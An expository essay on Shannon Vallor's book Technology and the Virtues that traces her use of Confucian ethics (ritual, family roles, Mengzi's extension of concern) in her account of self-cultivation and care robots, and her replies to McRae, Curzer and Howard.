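# Confucian ethics in Shannon Vallor's Technology and the Virtues

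## Why Vallor turned to Confucian ethics, 2010 to 2016

*Technology and the Virtues: A Philosophical Guide to a Future Worth Wanting* (2016) is a book of moral philosophy about the character people need to live well with new technologies. It combines ancient Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics and applies them together to social media, surveillance, robots and biomedical enhancement. Confucian ethics is the Chinese tradition that goes back to Confucius, in the 6th and 5th centuries BCE. The book draws on it to help explain how people improve their characters and how their duties depend on their relationships.

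Shannon Vallor is an American philosopher of technology who taught at Santa Clara University in California when she wrote *Technology and the Virtues*. She now holds a chair in the ethics of data and artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh.

### The problem of an opaque future

Vallor (2016) begins the book's introduction, *Envisioning the Good Life in the 21st Century and Beyond*, with the oldest question in ethics, what kind of life is worth choosing. She identifies a fairly new obstacle to answering it, which she calls acute technosocial opacity. This is our growing inability to foresee how technology will change social life, and therefore what a good life will require.

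The "social" in "technosocial" matters because Vallor thinks gadgets are easier to predict than how people will live with them. She illustrates this with "The Veldt", a 1950 Ray Bradbury story about a family whose automated house has taken over all their work. Bradbury got the smart home roughly right, as well as the children, who fly into a rage at the thought of losing their electronic playroom. But the mother complains that she has too little to do and too much time to think, which hardly any parent with a smartphone would recognise.

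Vallor thinks this should trouble moral philosophers because a moral norm moves people only when they can picture how following it now will make life better later. Plato, Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that, wars and natural disasters aside, their children would face much the same moral situations as they did, but people today cannot assume this.

She then argues that the two dominant modern theories cope badly. The 18th-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a single test of right action, the categorical imperative. An act passes only if you could will that everyone in a relevantly similar situation act on the same principle. Lying to save trouble is wrong because nobody can will a world in which everyone does it. A Kantian deciding whether to will a world of pervasive surveillance would need to know what will happen to the recordings, who will control them and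 who will get to see them. To will a future full of social robots, she would need to know what roles the robots will play and how they will change the way people treat each other. Biomedical enhancement is even harder to judge, since the changes might damage the capacity for moral reasoning on which Kant's test relies. Vallor writes that the uncertainties will "swamp the cognitive powers of any Kantian agent".

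A Kantian can reply that Kant's test applies to the principle behind an act, while Vallor's examples move from acts (telling a lie) to whole states of the world (a future full of robots). Someone deciding whether to record a neighbour in secret can apply the test without forecasting the future of the surveillance industry. Vallor's argument is stronger where nobody yet knows what the act amounts to. For example, a daughter who hands part of her father's care to a robot cannot properly state the principle she is acting on until she knows whether the machine will supplement her visits or replace them.

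Vallor objects that nobody can do the calculations required by utilitarianism, the view of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill that one should choose whatever promises the greatest happiness for all affected. Outcomes have no reliable probabilities, many effects come from the combined choices of large numbers of people, and technologies interact with each other and with institutions. The stakes make this worse, since they include what Vallor, following the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, calls "Ultimate Harm", the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth. Geoengineering might prevent such a catastrophe or cause one, and no one knows enough to work out the odds. Her best argument starts from Mill's claim that utilitarianism is practicable because humanity had already spent centuries learning what makes people happy. People learned this in a familiar environment, but the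 environment now changes within a single lifetime.

Mill's point also counts against virtue ethics, because virtues depend on accumulated experience too. People formed the habits that count as honesty or patience in particular surroundings, and those surroundings are changing. Vallor partly concedes this in a remark quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, that people "have never been less certain what honesty as a virtue looks like". The argument from opacity alone therefore shows only that the rival theories do badly. To show that virtue ethics does better, Vallor also needs the premise that good character carries over into unforeseen situations more reliably than rules or forecasts do.

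She does hold that premise. Virtues, in her words, are "ideally suited for adaptation" to open-ended encounters with technology, since a person of good judgment can notice what is new in a situation and adjust. This is plausible, as a patient and observant nurse will probably cope better with an unfamiliar machine at the bedside than a colleague who has only a rulebook that predates it. But it is a claim about how people learn, and the opacity of the future is not evidence for or against it. Vallor accordingly promises only a "strategy" for coping with that opacity, not a solution. She accepts that no ethical framework can remove it, and compares the virtues she has in mind to a blind man's cane.

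Vallor also describes a practical difficulty she calls a bootstrapping problem, in which people need good judgment about technology to see how badly they lack it. More invention will not help while inventors and their customers have the same failings. She proposes that traditional methods of moral education first give people the motive to design better technologies. Those technologies then encourage better habits, which lead to better designs. Because this plan depends on tried methods for forming character, Vallor looks for them in the ancient schools.

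### Virtue ethics and the twelve technomoral virtues

Virtue ethics starts from good character and how it is formed, instead of from rules or consequences. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022), a paper that applies Vallor's book to the design of computer systems, distinguishes ethical theories by their basis for judging an action, which can be the duties that guide it, its outcomes, or the qualities of the person who acts.

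A technomoral virtue is an existing human moral capacity adapted to the demands of life with new technologies. Vallor does not propose new character traits, because she thinks any workable virtue has to fit basic human moral psychology. She also did not coin the word "technomoral", as Irina Raicu notes in *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality*, a report on a talk Vallor gave in May 2016, a few months before the book came out. The book contains twelve technomoral virtues. The definitions below condense those quoted in *Shannon Vallor's technomoral virtues*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong.

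| Virtue | Meaning in a life with new technologies |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Respect for truth, with the practical skill to express it appropriately |
| Self-control | Choosing, and ideally wanting, the things that contribute most to flourishing |
| Humility | Recognising the limits of technical knowledge and giving up blind faith in human mastery |
| Justice | Seeking a fair distribution of technology's benefits and risks |
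| Courage | Intelligent fear and hope about what technology may bring |
| Empathy | Openness to letting other people's emotions move one to caring action |
| Care | Meeting other people's needs in person, with skill and feeling |
| Civility | Deliberating and working with fellow citizens of a networked world |
| Flexibility | Adjusting action, belief and feeling to unfamiliar or unstable conditions |
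| Perspective | Understanding moral events as parts of a larger whole |
| Magnanimity | Moral ambition and leadership, above petty quarrels |
| Technomoral wisdom | Uniting the other eleven virtues in one well-lived life |

Vallor offers this loose list as a starting point and expects people to revise it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that honesty and courage each respond to a specific kind of good or evil, whereas an Aristotelian might say that flexibility and perspective are part of every virtue rather than virtues in themselves. The reviewer also finds the list highly abstract, with most of its content still to be settled. Nearly everyone admires courage and justice, but it is hard to say what they require of someone who designs a care robot or answers a stranger online, and how a person comes to have them.

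### The Confucian background

Kongzi (Confucius is the Latin form of his name) founded the tradition. In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings and conversations, he mostly answers practical questions from students and officials. Mengzi (Mencius), in the 4th century BCE, held that everyone is born with the beginnings of virtue, such as the alarm anyone would feel on seeing a small child about to fall into a well. Xunzi, who lived in the 4th and 3rd centuries BCE, disagreed with Mengzi about human nature and ranked doing what is right above obeying one's father.

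The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* explains four terms that recur in the discussion of Vallor's book. One is *ren*, the central Confucian virtue, which translators render as humaneness, benevolence or goodness. The word once described the fine appearance of an aristocrat. In the *Analects* it means an excellence that anyone can attain, sometimes specifically care for others and sometimes complete virtue.

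*Li*, or ritual, covers ceremony, manners and everyday conduct, and it concerns both what a person does and how he does it. Kongzi accepted a cheaper silk cap for ceremonies in place of the traditional linen one, but he rejected the newer habit of bowing to a ruler at the top of the steps instead of at the bottom, apparently because it presumed permission to come up.

The term *junzi* originally meant "prince's son" and refers to the exemplary person, whose conduct others learn from. Filial duty is the respect and care that children owe their parents, and it can outrank public justice. When a governor praised a man for reporting his own father's theft of a sheep, Kongzi answered that in his village fathers and sons covered up for each other. His answer reflects a wider Confucian doctrine that people owe moral concern to everyone, but more of it to those closest to them.

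Vallor takes comparable material from the other two schools. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) explains Aristotle's practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, as the good judgment a person needs, in addition to good character, to act appropriately in each case. Vallor reads the Buddhist path as a lifelong discipline of intention, attention and conduct that weakens a person's belief in a permanent self and opens her to the suffering of others.

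### From Aristotle alone to three traditions

Vallor at first drew on a narrower range of sources. In a 2010 article she argued that philosophers of information technology should make more use of virtue ethics, and she asked how social networking sites might affect patience, honesty and empathy. She presented virtue ethics as a complement to other moral theories and a corrective to a utilitarian bias in the empirical research. Only later did she argue that opacity disables those other theories. In 2012 she measured online friendship against Aristotle's ideal of friendship between good people, which involves reciprocity, empathy, self-knowledge and a shared life. She found that social media could support this ideal, especially as an addition to meeting face to face. She had the most difficulty with the shared life, and she ended with doubts about whether Aristotle's ideal still suited the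 21st century.

Both articles list Aristotle in their references but no Confucian or Buddhist classics. In *Technology and the Virtues: a Response to My Critics*, Vallor (2017) complained that scholars who apply virtue ethics in English tend to trace it to the Greeks alone. She included both articles in this criticism because, by leaving out the broader context, they had "unwittingly" reinforced the impression that virtue ethics simply is an Aristotelian view.

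The book's second chapter gives a more ambitious reason to include the Confucians than correcting the record, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets it out with page references. Climate change, new pathogens, global markets and the demands of peace all require countries to coordinate, but the people who must do so do not share one idea of the good life. Vallor therefore wants a global technomoral virtue ethic that people from different moral cultures could draw on when they deliberate together. An ethic based only on Greek sources would be poorly suited to that purpose.

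Vallor had a precedent for comparing Aristotelian and Confucian ethics. In *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, Edward Slingerland had used Alasdair MacIntyre's outline of Aristotelian ethics to organise a reading of the *Analects*. He argued that the two traditions conceive of self-cultivation in structurally similar ways, which makes them comparable to a degree despite real differences.

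Vallor likewise compares structures and, according to *Shannon Vallor's technomoral virtues*, attributes four things to every virtue ethic: an idea of the highest human good, an idea of virtues as cultivated states that exemplary people display, a practical path of self-cultivation, and a view of what human beings are generally like. Classical Confucianism fits this description fairly easily. It has the *dao*, the way people ought to live; *ren* and the *junzi*; ritual as training; and Mengzi's theory of inborn moral beginnings. Whether that makes it a "virtue ethic" is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the label as safe in a broad sense, since the texts discuss ethics through virtues and ideals of the person. The label becomes contentious once "virtue" suggests qualities that someone could have in isolation from other people, and the philosopher Roger Ames prefers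 to call Confucian ethics an ethics of roles.

Vallor claims less about individual ideas. She describes "conceptual resonances" (p. 64), likenesses between ideas from different traditions that are close enough for useful discussion but fall short of equivalence. She does not equate *ren* with Greek virtue, or the *junzi* with Aristotle's man of practical wisdom. The most important resonance for her is the belief, shared by all three schools, that people can change their characters through practice, which she divides into seven elements. She expects the traditions to keep disagreeing about what the best life contains, but thinks a loose "pros hen pluralism" (*pros hen* is Aristotle's Greek for "toward one thing") should hold them together. Under this pluralism, different moral cultures keep their own views and share the practical goal of finding "some way to live well with one another" (pp.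 54–55).

Vallor does not accept any of the three traditions whole. She writes that each includes claims that are "simply wrong", either factually or morally (p. 35). This lets her adopt Kongzi's thoughts on family roles without his deference to rulers, much as modern Aristotelians have dropped Aristotle's defence of slavery. It also means that she chooses Confucian ideas for their usefulness to the shared project. Specialists in the other two traditions questioned her about this standard in 2017, and she defended it as suited to practical aims.

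A search for resonances with Aristotle is more likely to pick up some parts of Confucianism than others. Self-cultivation corresponds fairly well to Aristotle's habituation. Ritual is easier to miss because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its role in forming character is among the most distinctive features of Confucian ethics and has no comparable emphasis in Aristotle.

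## What the 2016 book takes from the Confucians

Moral self-cultivation is the deliberate, lifelong effort to improve one's own character. Vallor divides it into seven elements (p. 64): habituation, understanding one's relationships, self-examination, taking charge of one's own moral growth, attention to what matters morally, good practical judgment, and extending concern to others in the right way. She finds all seven in Aristotle, the Confucians and the Buddhists, but the Confucians contribute much more to some than to others.

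Vallor calls the elements "constitutive and enduring elements of virtue itself" (p. 66, quoted in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*), so nobody finishes one and moves on to the next. Even a very good person still has to practise and examine herself. *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* (2018), a review of the book, adds that people have to do this work together, because nobody can single-handedly build a society that sustains good habits.

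### Moral habituation and ritual

Moral habituation means becoming good by repeatedly doing good things. In the steps that *Shannon Vallor's technomoral virtues* quotes from the book, a learner starts by following people she admires and does what is right, or nearly right, in the circumstances. Acts she used to find painful or unattractive become easier and then pleasant, and the pleasure makes her more willing to continue. Vallor had earlier used honesty as an example in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). A beginner tells the truth because an honest person guides her. With practice she sees for herself why honesty is good, and she learns when and how to tell the truth, to whom, and how much of it to tell.

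Nearly all of this has a parallel in Aristotle, who also thought that practice should change what people enjoy and relied on admirable people as models. Vallor gives the *junzi* the same "central role" as Aristotle's *phronimoi*, or people of practical wisdom. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh quote the passage in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018), a paper on how a robot might learn virtue from exemplars.

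Aristotle tells his readers to become brave by acting bravely, but he describes few exercises. The Confucians add ritual, which includes many exercises for greeting guests, serving elders, eating, dressing and mourning the dead. These train feeling as well as behaviour because they govern the manner of an act, which usually shows what a person feels. In the *Analects* (17.21), a disciple named Zai Wo proposes cutting the mourning period for a parent from three years to one. Kongzi asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade so soon. Zai Wo says he would, and Kongzi tells him to go ahead. After Zai Wo leaves, Kongzi remarks that he lacks *ren*, since every child spends three years in its parents' arms. The ritual forbids certain food and clothes, but Kongzi is asking whether Zai Wo has the feeling that should accompany it.

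Vallor is most interested in what she calls the aesthetic element of ritual, which keeps it "responsive and genuine, rather than rigid and rote". Someone who bows well has to notice the other person and the occasion, and she has to mean it. Vallor values this because technology may change people's surroundings too quickly for any fixed set of habits to remain suitable. A person might at first have to remind herself to put her phone away during meals as a courtesy, and later feel uncomfortable leaving it on the table. When another device replaces phones, that feeling can still guide her, although the original rule no longer applies.

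Vallor also cautions that habits might stop being habits at all if they had to change constantly. In that case, she wants innovation to slow down enough for people to form them. She does not say how fast is too fast. Wong later objected in *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology* that attempts to bring Confucian values into the field had paid too little attention to ritual.

### Relational understanding and the family

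Relational understanding means seeing one's duties in light of one's roles and particular relationships. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* divides it into two parts. A person keeps trying to get a more accurate view of her relationships, and she learns to use that view to judge what each requires of her in a given situation.

Vallor contrasts this with Kantian and utilitarian ethics, which she thinks portray the self as "an independent rational agent" (p. 76) who can and should act without guidance from others. *Shannon Vallor's technomoral virtues* adds that virtue ethicists are sceptical of thought experiments such as the veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. The experiment removes people's knowledge of whose mother, pupil or neighbour they are, which Vallor considers a large part of what they need to act well.

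The early Confucians held a strong version of this view. A child is a daughter and a younger sister long before she can choose anything, and she first learns affection, deference and fairness in those roles. The *Analects* (1.2) calls good conduct toward parents and elder brothers the root of *ren*. Mengzi (3A4) lists five basic relationships and what each requires: affection between father and son, righteousness between ruler and subject, separate duties for husband and wife, precedence between old and young, and trust between friends.

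Vallor thinks Confucian thought most clearly corrects Aristotle on the family, and she charges him with a "relative disinterest in the ethics of family life". He does discuss marriage and parents' love for their children in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but he treats them as kinds of friendship, and the friendship he admires most is between good adults who have chosen each other as equals. That model is not much help to a man whose mother can no longer wash or dress herself. He did not choose her, they are not equals now and were not when he was a child, and what he owes her may well be the most serious moral question in his life.

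Most of Mengzi's five relationships are unequal, so a person who learns her duties from her roles needs some way to tell when a role is unjust. Xunzi offers some help from within the tradition, since he ranks what is right above obedience to one's father. Vallor also allows herself to discard whatever is morally wrong in a tradition, but to do this she needs a standard that the roles do not provide.

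### Self-examination, self-direction, attention and judgment

In the next four elements the Confucians mostly agree with Aristotle. Reflective self-examination means regularly comparing one's conduct, thoughts and feelings with the person one hopes to become. People who know their own weaknesses can correct them, while others have to rely on general advice. In a well-known example from the *Analects* (1.4), the disciple Zengzi asked himself every day whether he had done his best for others, been trustworthy with his friends, and practised what his teacher passed on to him. All three questions concern his conduct toward other people, so even his private reflection was relational.

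Vallor cites Aristotle's advice to pull oneself away from one's natural inclination and toward the opposite extreme. Kongzi did much the same for his pupils (*Analects* 11.22). When two of them asked whether to act at once on what they had learned, he told the impulsive one to consult his father and elder brothers first and the hesitant one to go ahead.

Intentional self-direction begins when a person takes responsibility for her own character and wants to be good for its own sake, whether or not anyone admires her. Vallor describes the aim as "the type of being that is worthy of my becoming in this world" (p. 97). By "complete" she means that a person's beliefs, desires, feelings and physical movements are all engaged in the effort, not that the person is perfect (p. 94). She accepts that this is hard for people whose basic needs are unmet. Mengzi (1A7) similarly told a king that ordinary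 people without a steady livelihood will not have steady hearts, and that a ruler who lets them fall into crime and then punishes them has set a trap for them.

Perceptual attention to moral salience is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and understand why. Vallor's simple case, retold in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, is a hungry coyote stalking a toddler, which closely resembles Mengzi's child at the edge of a well. Almost anyone would see the danger in either case and want to help. It is much harder to tell whether a stranger studying a map is lost or planning a route. Vallor admits that classical virtue ethics is "undertheorized" on how people develop such attention, and she credits the Buddhists, more than the Confucians, with making it central.

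Prudential judgment is the ability to choose well "among the most appropriate and effective means available" for a good end (p. 105). Aristotle's account of practical wisdom is the fullest ancient treatment of it, but the Confucians had the idea too. Ritual in Mengzi's time forbade a man to touch his sister-in-law's hand. Asked whether a man should let her drown rather than break this rule, Mengzi answered that only a wolf would do that (4A17). He did not treat ritual as binding in every case, which matters for Vallor's claim that virtue ethics is better suited than rules to unfamiliar situations.

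### Extending concern outward

The last of the seven elements is the extension of moral concern, which means widening care beyond those closest to us. Vallor insists that it be appropriate, so a person has to judge well whom to care about, when, how much and in what way. She considers it the hardest element to cultivate and the point at which the moral self becomes complete in her sense (p. 111).

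On the same page she calls extension "a central and explicit theme in both Confucian and Buddhist thought" and its role in Aristotle "more obscure". She finds it in Aristotle through what she describes as a speculative reconstruction of his idea of complete friendship, a reading Howard Curzer later disputed. The Confucians start from a relationship other than friendship. *Love's extension*, a study of love in Confucian thought, notes that their texts have nothing like Aristotle's detailed analysis of friendship, and that they often present friends as people who help each other improve.

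Confucian care is graded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "care with distinctions", since strangers count but family comes first. In Mengzi's best-known lesson on it (1A7), a king sees a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice, cannot bear the sight, and orders his men to use a sheep instead. *Temptation in Mengzi 1A7* explains that for Mengzi this proves the king already has a heart that "cannot bear others' suffering". To govern well, he has to extend the compassion he showed the ox to his own subjects, whom he is neglecting, rather than acquire a new feeling or principle. Mengzi likewise advises people to treat their own elders as elders should be treated, then extend this to the elders of others.

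In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares this method with the Golden Rule. A person following the Golden Rule imagines herself in someone else's place and asks how she would want to be treated. In what Schwitzgebel calls Mengzian Extension, she starts from the concern she already feels for people near her and extends it to people further away. He finds this attractive both as ethics and as psychology, though he thinks researchers have explored it much less than the Golden Rule. It also takes less imagination, because she only has to see that a stranger is like someone she already cares about, rather than pretend to be the stranger.

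Graded care fits awkwardly with some of the problems that led Vallor to write the book. Emissions and new pathogens harm people on other continents and people not yet born, and a doctrine that puts one's own family first could excuse neglecting them. Vallor could answer that extension requires us to care more about distant people than we do now, though not necessarily about everyone equally. But roles give little guidance about future generations. In her reply to her critics, Vallor notes that the civic virtue of loyalty becomes "newly problematic" once we owe fundamental duties to people with whom we have no direct relations.

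Vallor takes from the Confucians the idea of where concern starts and how it should spread. Much of the practical training in extending it comes from Buddhist meditations in which a person mentally exchanges places with another being (p. 116). She suggests that people develop new versions of these for things nobody evolved to care about, such as the climate or the oceans.

### Robots that look after people

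Chapter 9 is about robots at war and at home, and its discussion of care uses several of the seven elements at once. Vallor had already written about care robots in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), where she considered robots that would assist or replace the people who look after the old, the young, the sick and the disabled. She argued that philosophers had neglected the moral value of caregiving to the caregiver, and that anyone judging such robots should weigh it alongside the effects on the people receiving care.

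In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) describes the worry in terms borrowed from the sociology of work. Automatic machine tools made many machinists' skills less valuable in the 20th century, while other workers acquired new skills in engineering and offices. Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill when technology removes opportunities to practise it. Vallor's examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. She thinks technology could also improve people's moral skills, but that market and cultural forces do not currently favour this.

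On this argument, people acquire the virtue of care, like any other virtue, only through practice. If machines do most of the feeding, washing and comforting, fewer people will get that practice, and fewer will become caring. A son who helps his mother through dementia may slowly learn to tell whether she is frightened or only being stubborn, and to bathe her without humiliating her. If a robot looks after her instead, he may be no better prepared to care for his wife if she falls ill.

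Vallor claims in *The Future of Military Virtue* that moral skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. A person can know exactly how to comfort someone and not bother to do it. She also says in the same paper that whether a technology deskills people is "an empirical question that depends upon the particular context of use". The argument does not establish how much practice a person needs. An hour a day with his mother might be enough for the son, especially if the robot's help lets him arrive rested.

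Vallor allows in chapter 9 that robots might well help people care for each other better, and she later called that "a real and welcome possibility". An exhausted carer who does all the lifting herself may learn resentment instead of patience. According to Vallor, whether robots improve care will depend on the virtues of the people who design, use and regulate them. This brings back the bootstrapping problem from the book's introduction, because the designers and regulators must also have learned to care somewhere.

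### Mengzi's troubles and the soldier

Vallor cites Mengzi for the idea that there are troubles "a good human being will not avoid" (p. 215). The remark appears in the chapter's section on military robots and courage, but it also applies to caregiving. It comes from *Mengzi* 6A10, where Mengzi says he likes both fish and bear's paw, and would choose the bear's paw if he could not have both. Likewise, he wants both life and righteousness, and would give up his life for righteousness. He hates death, but he hates some things more, so there are troubles he does not avoid.

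Mengzi's remark adds to the argument from deskilling, which gives a person a reason to accept hard tasks while she is still learning, because they will improve her. That argument applies less to someone whose character is already good, who might reasonably hand over the work and keep the virtue. Mengzi would answer that a good person sometimes stays with a trouble because leaving it would be wrong, whatever staying does for her character. He did not mean every trouble, and owning a washing machine makes no one a worse person. Relational understanding can help sort them, since a mother's fear at night is her son's business in a way that her laundry may not be. The remark can also do harm if applied carelessly. Families have long left the care of the old to daughters and daughters-in-law, and telling these women that good people do not avoid such troubles could keep the burden on them.

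Vallor makes the same kind of argument about soldiers. She argues that courage, integrity, honour and compassion help to separate legitimate military force from criminal or mercenary violence, and that soldiers acquire these virtues by practising moral judgment in the use of force. Automated weapons could make that practice redundant, even if a human supervisor can still intervene. In *Armed Robots and Military Virtue*, Vallor holds that this could damage soldiers' virtues whether or not the robots reduce casualties. Her argument gives a reason to count that loss, but it cannot show that the loss outweighs the lives saved, and soldiers' families may well prefer that robots be used.

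### What Aristotle could have supplied

Vallor could have made most of this argument without the Confucians, and she more or less did in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). That paper mentions Confucian and Buddhist ethics among the classical traditions of virtue, but it takes the link between skill and virtue from Aristotle. He says that a virtuous person must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm character. The *Nicomachean Ethics* also explains how virtue depends on practice, how it differs from skill, and what role models play. Aristotle has a full account of courage in battle too, so Mengzi's remark adds less to the military case than to the case of care.

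The Confucian material makes the biggest difference to care within families. It explains why a particular person should care for a particular parent, which a general virtue of care does not. It also supports a higher standard for what counts as care. Kongzi complained that people called a son filial if he kept his parents fed (*Analects* 2.7). He said that people also feed their dogs and horses, and that without respect he could not see the difference. A robot that delivered every meal on time would count as filial by the standard he criticized.

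Mengzi's account of extension adds a further consequence to the deskilling argument. If people learn to care about strangers by extending what they feel for their own families, then a society that leaves the care of its parents to machines could lose skill in nursing and also weaken the family feeling from which concern for strangers grows. This depends on Mengzi being right about moral psychology, and plenty of people who had little family life grow up to care a great deal about strangers. But the argument can't be drawn from Aristotle's account of friendship, at least without the reconstruction that Vallor calls speculative.

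## The first critics and Vallor's reply, 2017 and 2018

In March 2017 the philosophers Emily McRae, Howard Curzer and Don Howard discussed *Technology and the Virtues* with Vallor at an American Philosophical Association meeting in Kansas City. McRae is a scholar of Buddhism, Curzer works mainly on Aristotle, and Howard is a philosopher of science. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published their commentaries and Vallor's reply together in 2018. None of the three focused on Confucianism, but several of their objections apply to it, and Vallor's answers commit her to views about it.

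### Whether the Confucian material is ornamental

In *Finding a Place for Buddhism in the Ethics of the Future*, McRae (2018) welcomed the book's Buddhist ideas because philosophers who write about virtue still rarely look beyond Aristotle. But she asked whether Buddhism was only ornamental in a neo-Aristotelian project (one that updates Aristotle's ethics). She also thought it lopsided to compare a single Greek thinker with a tradition that spans continents and millennia.

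Vallor answered the second complaint by pointing out that modern Aristotelians disagree with Aristotle and with each other. They reject his views on women and slavery, and some drop his claim that human beings have a natural function. Her book also uses Thomas Aquinas, Alasdair MacIntyre, Martha Nussbaum and John McDowell. This shows that the Aristotelian side includes more than Aristotle, but it also strengthens McRae's main charge, because the more Aristotelians the book draws on, the more likely it is that its argument depends mainly on them.

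Vallor then asked the same question about her Confucian material and gave four reasons for including both traditions. The first is to correct the habit of crediting virtue ethics to the Greeks alone. A good chapter of history would also do this, and the correction doesn't affect any judgment about a robot or a phone. Her second reason is that anyone looking for a global ethic should survey the major traditions, just as an architect reviewing the world's designs should look beyond Greek columns, lintels and friezes. This is a reason to study other traditions, but someone might study them all and still choose a Greek ethic.

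The third reason is the need for global cooperation, and acknowledging traditions as robust as Aristotle's is a step toward it. Here the Confucians do widen the audience, and Vallor could fairly say that a wider audience is part of her conclusion. But although a reader in Seoul who sees her own tradition treated with respect has a reason to join the discussion, she doesn't yet know what her tradition has changed in it.

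The last of the four is that the other traditions show how widely people have believed in moral cultivation. This counts as evidence because the early Confucians knew nothing of Aristotle, and if they also concluded that practice can change a person's character, it is more likely that both noticed something true. But later in the same reply, Vallor tells Howard that the three traditions she chose share "especially strong resonances" on self-cultivation, so their agreement is partly a result of her choice.

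Vallor also says that her comparison rests mostly on abstract ideas, and that at the concrete level none of the three traditions "can be our immediate guides to living well with new technologies". Confucian ethics can then add little to her argument, because it mainly confirms Aristotle where the two agree, and she does not want to follow it directly where they differ. Her best defence is a remark outside the four reasons, that Confucian thought corrects Aristotle's neglect of family life. That correction changes a conclusion, because it affects who owes care to an ageing parent and what counts as giving it. Ritual also contributes to her argument, since she turns to it when Curzer asks how anyone could form stable habits while technology keeps changing.

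One of McRae's two narrower questions was whether Buddhists rely on moral exemplars as Aristotle and the Confucians do. She doubted it, since what is best for a Buddhist depends on what she is psychologically capable of at the time. Vallor agreed, and suggested that the Buddhist approach might even be a richer way of using exemplars. The contrast with the Confucians is too sharp, though, as Kongzi gave two pupils opposite answers to the same question because their temperaments differed.

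McRae also asked how a tradition that denies a lasting self can talk about character. Vallor replied that moral practice requires only the belief that sustained effort can noticeably change the sort of person you are. A Buddhist who thinks the self is an illusion can still see that her temper has improved. This answer succeeds, and it would also help Vallor with a Confucian version of the problem, which nobody raised in Kansas City.

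### What remains of the shared elements

Curzer objected that Aristotle, the Confucians and the Buddhists mean different things by moderation. For Aristotle, a virtue lies between two vices, as courage does between cowardice and rashness. The Confucian term *zhongyong*, often translated as "the mean", joins a word for the centre, *zhong*, to one that some commentators read as "the ordinary". The classic text of that name also uses *zhong* for the mind's state before joy or anger arises. The Buddhist Middle Way avoids both indulgence and self-torment.

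Vallor called these criticisms "well founded" and tried only to soften them. She pointed out that Aristotle's own doctrine of the mean is loose, because nobody can be too just and some virtues lie much closer to one extreme than to the other. She treated the mean as a rule of thumb and thought it enough that all three traditions care about "appropriate measure" and "balance". But nearly everyone cares about these things. A utilitarian wants a proportionate response as much as a Confucian does, so this likeness does not distinguish virtue ethics from its rivals.

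The Confucian view is more interesting on how a person finds the right measure. Aristotle leaves this to good judgment, but Kongzi's learner can also rely on ritual, without which, Kongzi says, respect becomes wearisome and courage becomes disorder (*Analects* 8.2). Suppose a woman can check on her father through a camera in his kitchen. Aristotle would tell her to look neither too often nor too seldom. A Confucian might start from the manners of visiting and ask what she should do, in place of knocking, before she looks.

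Curzer's other comparative objection was that Aristotle has no concept of extending moral concern. Vallor replied that if her speculative reading of him fails, "so much the worse for Aristotle". Her project is practical and does not depend on any ancient author being right. This is a fair defence of her advice, but it means giving up her claim that all three traditions contain all seven elements of self-cultivation.

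It also gives her a better answer to McRae than any of the four reasons. If Aristotle never thought about extending concern, an ethic built from Aristotle alone would lack the element Vallor considers hardest to cultivate, and the Confucians and Buddhists would have to supply it. Vallor does not make this connection in her reply.

Vallor falls back instead on conceptual resonance, and grants that virtually all direct comparisons between virtue concepts from different cultures fail at some level. She points out that speakers of different languages still manage to communicate, although their words do not match exactly. That is true, but speakers also find out when they have misunderstood each other, for example when a waiter brings the wrong dish. Vallor gives no comparable way to tell when a resonance is too weak to count.

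The book's distinction between thin and thick moral concepts clarifies Vallor's position. Damien Williams's *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* explains that a thin concept is only the "skeleton of an idea", while a thick one has the details that make a tradition distinctive. After Curzer's objections, the three traditions still share a thin concept, that people become good through guided practice. Slingerland had already argued roughly this for Aristotle and Kongzi. Beyond that, the seven elements look more like a list that Vallor assembled from traditions with different strengths. Someone trying to improve her character can use such a list wherever its items came from, but it is much weaker as proof that the traditions already agree.

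### Whether care robots make care less necessary

Curzer also doubted that technology makes Vallor's twelve virtues especially necessary. Vallor answered that a virtue can be especially important now even if people's ancestors needed it just as much. But she thinks people need empathy and perspective more than they did in antiquity, because one country's technology can now spoil another's air and water, and people can make the planet unlivable for later generations.

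Curzer and Vallor disagreed most sharply about care. Curzer argued that people need the virtue of care less as machines take over the tasks of caring. He also thought care robots would probably increase human caring. Vallor flatly rejected the first claim and found it somewhat in tension with the second. The two claims are more compatible than she allowed. Cars made strong legs less necessary for getting to work, but many people still took up running. Robots might likewise make care less necessary and leave people with more energy for it.

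Her other, stronger argument is that care is a basic moral skill without which nobody can hope to flourish with other people. Curzer's claim is about care tasks, such as feeding and washing, while Vallor treats care as part of a good relationship. Even if a robot feeds and bathes a mother, her son may or may not notice that she is lonely. Kongzi's complaint about sons who merely kept their parents fed would have helped Vallor here, but she did not use it. She said only that nobody should assume they know whether a son relieved of the work would go on noticing.

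### Three traditions and the civic virtues

Howard asked why a book about a global community drew on only three traditions. Vallor replied that no single book could cover every tradition, and that she had wanted a "proof of concept" that virtue ethics is broad enough to resonate across many cultures. She named Islamic, Hindu, Orthodox Christian, Jewish, Native American and African moral traditions as ones she might have included, and admitted that some would be easier to bring in than others.

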